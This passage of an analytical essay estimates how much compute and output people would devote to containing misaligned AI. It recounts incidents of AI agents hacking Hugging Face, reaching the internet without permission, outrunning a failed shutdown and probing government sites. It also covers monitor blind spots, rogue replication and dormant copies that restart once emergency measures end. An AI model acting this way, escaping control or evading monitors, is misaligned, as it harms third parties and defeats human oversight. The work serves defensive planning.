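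| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide the test can continue | 23 |
| 4 July | An internal service fails after heavy use by agents | 16 |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find an intrusion and take the service offline | 15 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | 13 |
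| 8 July | The activity that leads to the attack begins | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 9 to 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | 4 |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert about its own systems | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises its role and stops the test | 0 |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models most responsible, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model.

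As with rearmament, the lag depends on the starting date. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The better starting point is 27 June, when people investigated an alert and made a decision about it, because the 8 May signal was one failed attempt by one agent. Counting from 27 June, OpenAI took 23 days to recognise what was happening and another 5 to stop the main model.

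Recognising the threat took more than four fifths of the time in this case, whereas in the world wars it was often quicker than building the weapons. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could act quickly because the agents were running on its own computers, and switching those off would remove most of their resources. The five days therefore don't indicate how long it would take to contain an AI system that has its own money and rented servers.

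Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI, as a customer, asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's data was safe.

The size of the adversary took even longer to establish. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people believed one or two agents had carried out the attack until METR and Redwood published their analysis on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. The number of agents is a crude measure of strength, but anyone who had used it to calculate a break-even share in July would have been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

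### What the investigation cost

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours to investigate the incident by 5 August. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. The company used its own AI models to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts estimated that the GPU hours were worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and Forlini considers $7 million a safe guess.

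The hours are equivalent to about 7,800 chips running day and night for the 16 days between 20 July and 5 August. That would have been 0.8 percent of the compute of a company with a million comparable chips, or 8 percent of the compute of a company with 100,000.

Forlini notes that OpenAI may have taken the extra compute from its research budget instead of buying it. The difference affects the company's accounts but not the security share, because a chip that searches logs instead of training a model is used for defence either way. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

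The dollar figure also depends on whether the compute is valued at OpenAI's cost or at its selling price. OpenAI reportedly earns a margin of about 70 percent on the compute it sells. If that margin is a share of the selling price, customers would have paid about $23 million for compute that cost the company $7 million.

Both amounts are much smaller than what the victim, Hugging Face, requested. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute to build cyber defences, about 14 times the likely cost of the investigation. Delangue had an obvious interest in naming a high figure, but an investigation also does much less than a defence, because it deals with an attack that is already over.

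### What the pauses cost

OpenAI also slowed its development of new models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. At the time, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Many tasks involving Astra, an unreleased model, also remained on hold until they could meet stricter security rules.

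News reports often call all of these measures "the pause", so it is easy to count one twice or miss one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, counts three pauses, not including a brief halt right after the company discovered its role in the attack. The two-week pause had ended by 18 August, but the other two had no end date.

The two weeks are 3.8 percent of a year. If the paused training normally used 30 percent of OpenAI's compute, the company gave up at most 1.2 percent of a year's compute, and less if it used those chips for something else. The delay probably mattered much more to OpenAI than the idle chips did, because the company is racing its competitors.

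A pause also differs from spending on defence, because pausing does not itself build defences. The defensive effort was the work OpenAI did during the pause, when it strengthened and tested its research systems and extended its monitoring. The pause still reduced the danger directly, because a model that is not running can't attack anyone. Defenders have this option only when they control the adversary.

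OpenAI probably did much of this in response to the attack, but it had other motives too, which makes the attack's share harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, and its internal rules committed it to pausing development at that point. But it named the attack as one of two developments that made the work urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the need to prepare for similar development outside the company as well.

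The next pause came a month later. On 20 September an agent in training reached the live internet when it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), from IANS (the Indian news agency, not the security research firm), quotes the company's account. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

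The wider pause was probably shorter than that. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after an announcement on Friday 25 September, which would make the pause about six days long. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

This pause covered more work than the summer one, and the company reached a broad halt within days of the incident instead of weeks. A defender that has just been through an emergency seems to react faster to the next. The September incident also shows that two months of extra effort had not made the systems secure.

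### Why monitoring does not take a fifth of OpenAI's compute

Monitoring is the largest ongoing use of resources for safety that OpenAI has quantified. Its new system monitors what models do and how they reason, and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems for closer inspection. OpenAI estimates that this takes "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it.

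eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* illustrates how the figure can go wrong. The article reports the 20 percent correctly as a share of the monitored work, but then describes it as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to watching other models. That would be true only of a cluster with four units of monitored work for every unit of monitoring, and 20 percent overhead means five to one.

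For the company as a whole, the share depends on how much work the system covers. If c is the monitored inference as a fraction of all the compute OpenAI uses for purposes other than monitoring, then

monitoring's share of total compute = 0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c)

| Fraction of other compute that is monitored | Monitoring's share of total compute |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
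| 10% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say which row applies. OpenAI did disclose that the monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools. It also covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models can use tools, if the models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It does not cover older models serving customers or the part of training that adjusts a model instead of running it.

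Suppose research takes half of the company's compute, 60 percent of research is training and evaluation of the kinds covered, and two thirds of that training and evaluation is inference. Then c is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67, or 20 percent, and monitoring takes a little under 4 percent of all compute. The three inputs are guesses, but all of them would have to be close to 100 percent for monitoring to take nearly a fifth of all compute.

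Mowshowitz thinks the coverage, though incomplete, includes most of what matters. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, because the riskiest work doesn't have to use the most compute. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon joked that the company had now achieved "superalignment", a reference to its earlier 20 percent pledge. That pledge was for research on controlling future systems, while the new 20 percent is for monitoring current ones.

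Monitoring also addresses the threat directly, unlike most military spending. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. If the system works as intended, an alert like the one on 27 June would lead to a halt in about an hour, instead of the more than three weeks OpenAI took. Against an adversary that grows quickly, responding that fast could help more than spending a much larger share of resources later.

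The intention may not work in practice. Roon warns that monitoring software sometimes fails and that people stop reading alerts after too many false ones. The Next Web reports that Pachocki has acknowledged that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no amount. If the system monitors between a tenth and a half of the company's other compute, and alignment research takes 1 to 5 percent, together they take roughly 3 to 14 percent. OpenAI's share has probably risen severalfold from the Superalignment team's 1 to 2 percent, though part of the apparent rise comes from counting more kinds of work. This range overlaps with the 7 to 22 percent that states have spent on serious wars that did not threaten their existence,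 but it is far below the shares they spent in the Second World War.

### What other developers did

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic found three such cases when it reviewed its records in response to the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic nevertheless published a 186-page risk report in August and argued that it did not need to slow down or pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the difference between the companies but adds that neither was stopping.

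Anthropic could be right to spend little more after a rival's accident, because a developer whose protection works well needs less of it. OpenAI also had more to repair. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs sounded like the basics, so some of OpenAI's new effort may only have brought it up to a standard that others already met.

But the three cases weaken Anthropic's argument, because the company found them only after someone else's accident gave it a reason to look. It also has a commercial interest in concluding that it can continue. And it had already made pausing easier to avoid. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It justified the withdrawal partly by what happens when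 one developer pauses alone, which is again the free-riding problem.

The leading developers signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. By late September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The letter may make it easier to agree on a pause that no company would choose alone, though it doesn't itself move any compute to defence.

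### What governments did

American officials mostly responded with legal demands. The Jerusalem Post reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, after a coalition of states had written to the company to demand transparency and accountability. Other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. These steps take a few lawyers' time in each state, but they could push OpenAI to spend far more. That spending would appear in a private budget, so an estimate based only on government spending would miss it.

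Members of Congress also called for new safeguards. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu has described one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. Judged by the stages used for rearmament, a bill is evidence that some legislators have noticed a threat, but not yet that the government has agreed to act or voted any money.

In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. But he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there, according to Condon. OpenAI writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

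### The party at fault and everyone else

One can read these events as encouraging. Within five days of recognising its role, OpenAI had shut down the main model, and within a month it had paused valuable training, searched billions of records and introduced monitoring with a substantial continuing cost. No state in the two world wars changed its use of resources so quickly, and OpenAI acted without a government order.

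A less encouraging reading is that hardly anyone else mobilized. Other developers reviewed their own systems and signed a letter, and governments asked questions. One developer's mobilization has a limited effect on the group's safety share, which is an average weighted by each developer's resources. Suppose that OpenAI has a quarter of all developers' compute and raises its safety share from 2 to 10 percent, while the others stay at 2. The group's share rises only to 4 percent. As a share of the whole economy's resources, the change would be too small to see.

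Both readings fit the evidence, but the second is less certain than it looks. Developers and governments don't have to announce what they spend, and OpenAI disclosed more than most because the public was already watching it. Others also had less reason to act. The attack killed nobody and ended within a week, so a government's small response doesn't prove it would respond weakly to something worse.

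OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to pause. It faced possible legal claims and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its agents had also broken into its internal systems. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the company paused out of self-interest, since nobody wants to train models that keep attacking the machines they run on. Mowshowitz agrees that incentives played a large part but gives the company some credit for acting on them.

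If self-interest explains most of the response, OpenAI's new share is a good estimate only for developers that can trace the damage to their own models and expect to pay for it. No company would have that reason to spend so much if the AI system had left its developer's computers or its developer had gone bankrupt.

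## Estimating the share an aligned majority would turn to containment

If a misaligned AI system runs on computers its developer doesn't control, everyone shares the job of containing it. Containment means finding the system, confining it or shutting it down, and denying it resources. The defender is the aligned majority, which consists of people and the AI systems that do what people intend. Suppose this majority holds 99 units of resources and misaligned AI holds 1.

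No defender has been in this position, so an estimate has to start from other cases and adjust for the differences. Peacetime spending on a single threat is usually a small fraction of 1 percent of output. Serious wars have taken 7 to 22 percent, and wars for survival as much as 40 to 55 percent. Some features of AI could make the aligned majority mobilize faster and further than those cases suggest, while others could hold it back.

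### Reasons to expect a larger share

A prepared AI developer could probably reassign much of its compute to containment in hours, because the same chips that answer customers' questions can search network logs. Wartime industry converted more slowly. A car factory needs new tools before it can make aircraft, and American munitions output took 2.4 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in the Second World War.

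That is a guess, because the published figures are only about stopping AI systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks models running across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. To switch the chips to defence, someone then has to load another model and give it useful defensive work. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used 3 million GPU hours in about 16 days, so a company can move thousands of chips to defence within days.

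Even an attempt to stop a model can fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail.

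Taking a few hours to move chips to security work matters much less than recognising the threat slowly. Suppose a developer normally devotes 2 percent of its compute to security and would devote 20 percent in an emergency. If it takes 23 days to recognise the emergency, as OpenAI did after its alert of 27 June, it would devote an average of 13 percent over the first 60 days. Taking one more day to move the chips would lower that average by only 0.3 percentage points.

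Better monitoring could shorten the longer delay. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been about ten days before OpenAI recognised its role.

Developers also have few idle chips. In September 2026 OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Compute for containment would therefore have to come from research or from customers. Companies can turn away new customers much more easily than they can cut off hospitals and banks that already rely on the service.

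AI workers need no training either, because a developer can copy a capable model onto every chip it frees and each copy starts with the same skills. A majority with 99 percent of the chips could run about 99 times as many copies as its adversary, so this ease of copying should favour the majority as long as its own copies are trustworthy. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, by contrast, argues that copying could let AI systems no more capable than people outnumber them and win by coordinating.

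The other 99 percent of resources may not all be on the right side, because copies of the same model are likely to share its faults. Suppose a third of the majority's compute runs the model that turned out to be misaligned. If the owners can wipe those chips and load a different model, they lose little. If those copies join the adversary and keep their chips, the adversary has 34 units of compute and the majority has 66. If half of the majority's security effort is useful, it would then have to devote 103 percent of its resources to security to break even. The assumption that 99 percent of resources are on the right side therefore matters more than any estimate of the share that side would devote to security.

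The highest shares in history came from states that recognised a threat to their survival, and a misaligned AI that tried to seize control of the world would threaten everyone's survival. Distance from the front reduced the number of soldiers that rich countries raised in the world wars, but it would offer little protection against such an AI. However, defenders might not recognise the threat as easily as the British did in 1940, when they knew who was bombing them. Countries don't mobilize 40 percent of their output to fight ordinary crime, and an AI system that steals money and compute without killing anyone could look like an ordinary criminal for a long time.

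### Coordinated shutdown and widespread defence

Paul Christiano expects that a majority could coordinate to shut down misaligned systems, and so do better than the strategy-stealing assumption implies. If the misaligned systems run on known servers, the servers' owners could turn them off with much less effort than the systems put into staying on. If each unit of the adversary's effort takes only a tenth of a unit of defence to counter, the break-even share falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

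The difficulty is getting everyone to take part in containment. Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff at a meeting about a possible voluntary pause by OpenAI and rival developers, but that agreement may be hard to reach. Such a pause would need only a few companies, whereas shutting down an escaped system could require help from every company, university and household whose computers it might use.

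Powerful AI systems also have no single off switch. Axios points out that they run across many computers, so companies are building layers of defences instead. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for instance, sells a tool that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, which helps only if the agent depends on credentials the operator controls. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence. That would make shutdown the default, but countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all advanced chips and protect it against tampering.

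Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, puts more weight on protecting possible victims. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The scenario gives the attacker extraordinary new technology but leaves everyone else's defences nearly unchanged. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus sensors in buildings.

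In the estimate for airborne disease, better air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A disease in which each case would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one person per case and die out.

Buterin's argument is a reason to raise the estimate of what each unit of defence achieves, more than a reason to raise the security share. Filters work against a pathogen whoever released it, so defenders don't have to identify the attacker first. But they have to install the filters before an attack, when the security share is lowest. Buterin concedes that many of the measures are unrealistic on a short timeline and that the case is speculative. The argument also requires that the hostile AI doesn't control every local security force, can't disable all defences by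 hacking them, and can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

These defences could deter an attack even if they would only partly stop it, since an AI in a strong position might not take the risk. Deterrence works less well on a system with little to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model expecting its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. This suggests that some early adversaries will be weak, which makes a starting point of 1 unit against 99 more plausible.

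*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* observes that infrastructure defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against a company or hostile state that used one. A government that doubts AI will ever rebel may therefore still pay for them as protection against foreign hackers. This should raise spending before a crisis, though probably not close to a wartime level.

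### Reasons to expect a smaller share

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that people would let well-behaved AI systems defend the world effectively. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Byrnes argues that people may not trust even their own AI systems with drastic action, and that responsible people are reluctant to use such systems aggressively. Responsible people also stay within law and custom, while a misaligned system doesn't have to.

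Suppose investigators trace a copy of the system to a server abroad whose owner refuses to cooperate. A law-abiding defender applies to a court and waits, while the system can break into another server in the meantime. Such restraint reduces both the amount of effort the majority makes and the fraction of it that is useful. If the useful fraction falls from a half to a tenth, the break-even share rises from 2 to 10 percent.

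But law and custom can change quickly in an emergency. Democracies conscripted millions of people and rationed food in the Second World War, and nobody has to trust an AI system to have a server switched off. Byrnes's argument is therefore much stronger for the first weeks than for an open conflict, when governments would have had reason and time to change the rules. It would still apply then if people could act only at human speed and the adversary could act faster.

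Governments may also aim their first response at the wrong enemy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that the research organisation RAND held in 2025. The 50 participants, about a third of them current or former American officials, played senior national security officials responding to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half of each exercise, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

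The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but against a rogue AI they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They considered these responses mutually exclusive. If a government divided its effort equally among three suspects, and only the part aimed at the rogue AI helped, the break-even share would rise from 2 to 6 percent. Preparing for war with China might also destroy the cooperation that containment needs.

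The participants named several measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. These would limit the harm from a wrong guess. The exercises can't be used to estimate what share of resources a government would commit, because the participants discussed options without having to commit any resources to them. The exercises are better evidence about preparedness, which the participants judged to be poor. They thought the United States had no detailed plan and little ability to shut down infected machines.

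Nobody has clear responsibility for doing this. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Information can also travel slowly between companies and governments. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026, and the authorities heard about it only in September.

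American lawmakers have started to assign duties. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, mentions laws on AI oversight in California, New York and Illinois, and a bill in Congress that would set a national standard for reporting potentially catastrophic incidents. A duty to report an incident doesn't establish who has to end it. But confused responsibilities may matter less than they seem to, since American munitions output grew extremely fast even though President Roosevelt's first four mobilization agencies all failed.

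### Why hidden systems are hard to eliminate

In a 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves and operate without human control, METR examined how hard it would be to shut down agents dispersed across many hidden groups of chips. Even a determined effort might miss some, because many AI chips are in places no government tracks, and some companies rent out servers without checking who the customer is. Agents with money could also pay people to buy and install hardware for them.

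The misaligned minority wouldn't need many chips to survive. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a model that takes up 5 terabytes needs about eight such servers, or 64 chips. If the world had 20 million comparable chips, a round number chosen for illustration, that would be 0.0003 percent of them.

But a system that can survive on 64 chips can't do much with them. In the same example, an adversary with 1 percent of the world's compute has 200,000 chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. The more it grows, the easier it is to find. Governments might not be able to prevent every crime that pays for the chips, but they could make large purchases and rentals much harder. METR's argument is therefore much more convincing about survival than about winning a contest for the world's resources.

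A defender can also multiply its spending on monitoring without a similar gain in useful effort. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. Running the same monitor ten times as often would therefore help only with those 12. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the real detection rate could be higher.

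The most drastic remedies are no more reliable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might try alone at short notice. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.

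Vermeer also considers shutting down the whole internet, but it has too many alternative routes for this to work completely. Another option Vermeer considers is releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power, but the hunting system might itself escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide.

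Containment may still be possible. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but says they are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. The three global options would be last resorts if local measures failed. They show that a very high security share late in a conflict may achieve little if the defender has nothing effective to spend it on.

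### The cost of switching things off

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes by how disruptive they are. The mildest affect at most one facility, such as a data centre. The next class includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and the most severe includes shutting down power and production. Gruetzemacher expects the step from restricting one data centre to wider restrictions to be abrupt, since a system that has spread beyond one facility has probably spread to many.

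Switching off infrastructure costs money without necessarily adding to the defensive effort. A month-long shutdown that halted a fifth of economic activity would cost 1.7 percent of a year's output, about two thirds of what the world spends on its armed forces. If the shutdown missed the rogue system, the majority would have lost this output and weakened itself, because it also needs computers and electricity to fight.

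Leaders might still be wrong to hesitate. If defeat would mean losing ten years of output and the shutdown would certainly prevent it, giving up 1.7 percent of one year's output is worthwhile when the chance of defeat is above 0.17 percent. If the shutdown has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the threshold rises to 1.7 percent. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before the most severe measures, which is reasonable for a shutdown that could cut off food, water and medical care for billions. For the milder shutdown in this example, waiting until everyone is sure would be much too cautious.

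Gruetzemacher argues that stockpiles and backup systems make leaders more willing to order a shutdown because they reduce the harm it would cause. Automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges could be installed now, with fairly little political resistance, for accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow. They would work better against accidents than against a deliberate adversary, which could adapt to a known trigger or wait until the systems came back on.

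### What each share would achieve

The arguments so far affect both the share of resources that defenders devote to security and how much of that effort is useful. To see how much the share matters, we can hold the other numbers fixed. If the defenders have 99 units of resources and half of their security effort is useful, their useful effort is 99 × 0.5 × the security share. The adversary has one unit and commits all of it.

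| Security share | Useful effort, compared with the adversary's | Times the adversary could double before matching it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 times | Already ahead | The majority treats the threat as ordinary cybercrime |
| 2.5% | 1.2 times | 0.3 | Governments and companies commit as much to containment as the world now spends on armed forces |
| 10% | 5 times | 2.3 | Most large governments and owners of compute agree on the threat and treat it like a serious war |
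| 42% | 21 times | 4.4 | Nearly everyone believes that survival is at stake, and there has been time to mobilize |

The 0.2 percent case is close to the share of output that the world spends on cybersecurity products. It would be enough only if containment were unusually cheap, as it might be if server owners cooperated in a shutdown. Reaching 2.5 percent would take either new spending on the scale of the world's military budgets or a huge diversion of existing forces from other threats.

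If the majority's chance of winning equals its part of the total effort, it wins 83 percent of the time when it devotes 10 percent of its resources to containment. At 42 percent, the American peak in 1943 and 1944, it wins 95 percent of the time. Most of the gain in safety therefore comes before the majority reaches a full wartime share, as long as the adversary stays small.

### A range for three stages

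The share depends on the resource, because compute can be redirected faster than a whole economy and a few companies own much of it. The ranges below are judgements based on the cases and arguments above. They cover only the share the majority would devote to containing this one adversary, and the true share could easily lie outside them.

| Stage | Share of compute | Useful effort from compute | Share of output | Useful effort from output |
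|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 0.5–5% | 0.2–2.5 | 0.02–0.2% | 0.01–0.1 |
| First year | 2–10% | 1–5 | 0.1–1% | 0.05–0.5 |
| Open conflict, after the build-up | 20–50% | 10–25 | 10–40% | 5–20 |

Each useful-effort column assumes that the adversary holds 1 unit of that resource. The first-week range for compute assumes that the developer responsible owns a quarter of the majority's compute. If it devotes 2 percent of its compute to containment and nobody else devotes any, the majority's share is 0.5 percent. If it devotes 10 percent and the others devote 3 percent, the share is about 5 percent. For output, the lower end matches the world's likely spending on pandemic preparedness, and the upper end is equivalent to redirecting all cybersecurity spending to this threat.

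OpenAI devotes an estimated 3 to 14 percent of its compute to monitoring and alignment research, which is a starting point for the first year. Reducing that by a quarter to two fifths to account for free-riding gives about 2 to 10 percent. Even the lower end may be too high, because the reduction is based on NATO and AI developers have no such alliance. The upper end of the range for output is slightly below the pace of British rearmament in the 1930s, which was about 1.2 percentage points of GDP a year.

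In an open conflict, the majority would know that it was fighting a dangerous AI, so free-riding would probably weaken. The ranges run from about the share that states have spent on serious but limited wars to about the share they have spent on wars of survival. The range for output is lower than the range for compute because some countries would stay out of the conflict and others would be too poor to mobilize much. The share of output would also take two or three years to reach its range, while the share of compute could reach its range in weeks once the owners agreed.

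The first year looks like the most dangerous stage. If the contest depends on compute, the majority's effort is between break-even and five times its adversary's. But an adversary that doubles every six months has 4 units by the end of the year, which raises the break-even share to 8 percent, close to the top of the range. If the contest depends on output, the majority has only half of its adversary's original effort even at the top of the first-year range. Assuming that half of the effort is useful is also generous early on, when the majority has few specialised tools and may still be arguing about who attacked it.

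A signed agreement among the largest owners of compute, for example, would justify a higher estimate for the first year, especially if it specified who could order a shutdown and the owners had practised one. A lower estimate would make sense if the escaped system looked harmless or people depended on it heavily.

### Common errors

The American share was still only 2 percent in 1940. The easiest mistake is to use the 1943 share by default, which would overstate the effort about twentyfold for a crisis that ended within a year of the first warning.

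Another error is to count all security spending as if it addressed one threat. If half of the roughly 4 percent of GDP that countries spend on security helped against a misaligned AI, the majority would have about 2 units of useful effort. Spending on securing AI systems is closer to 0.002 percent of world output, and if half of that helped, it would provide about 0.001 units. To choose a figure between these two, an estimator has to say which soldiers and police could find or stop an AI system and how soon.

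The majority may also forget an adversary that stays hidden. The formula compares total effort on each side, but the majority can't use its effort against something it hasn't found. If it eliminates 99 percent of an adversary, the remaining 1 percent needs fewer than seven doublings to recover, which takes about 20 months at one doubling every three months. Gruetzemacher describes how a system could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, with a program that monitors the news and restarts them once the emergency measures end. By then the majority may have returned its chips to customers and cut its security share back to the ordinary level.
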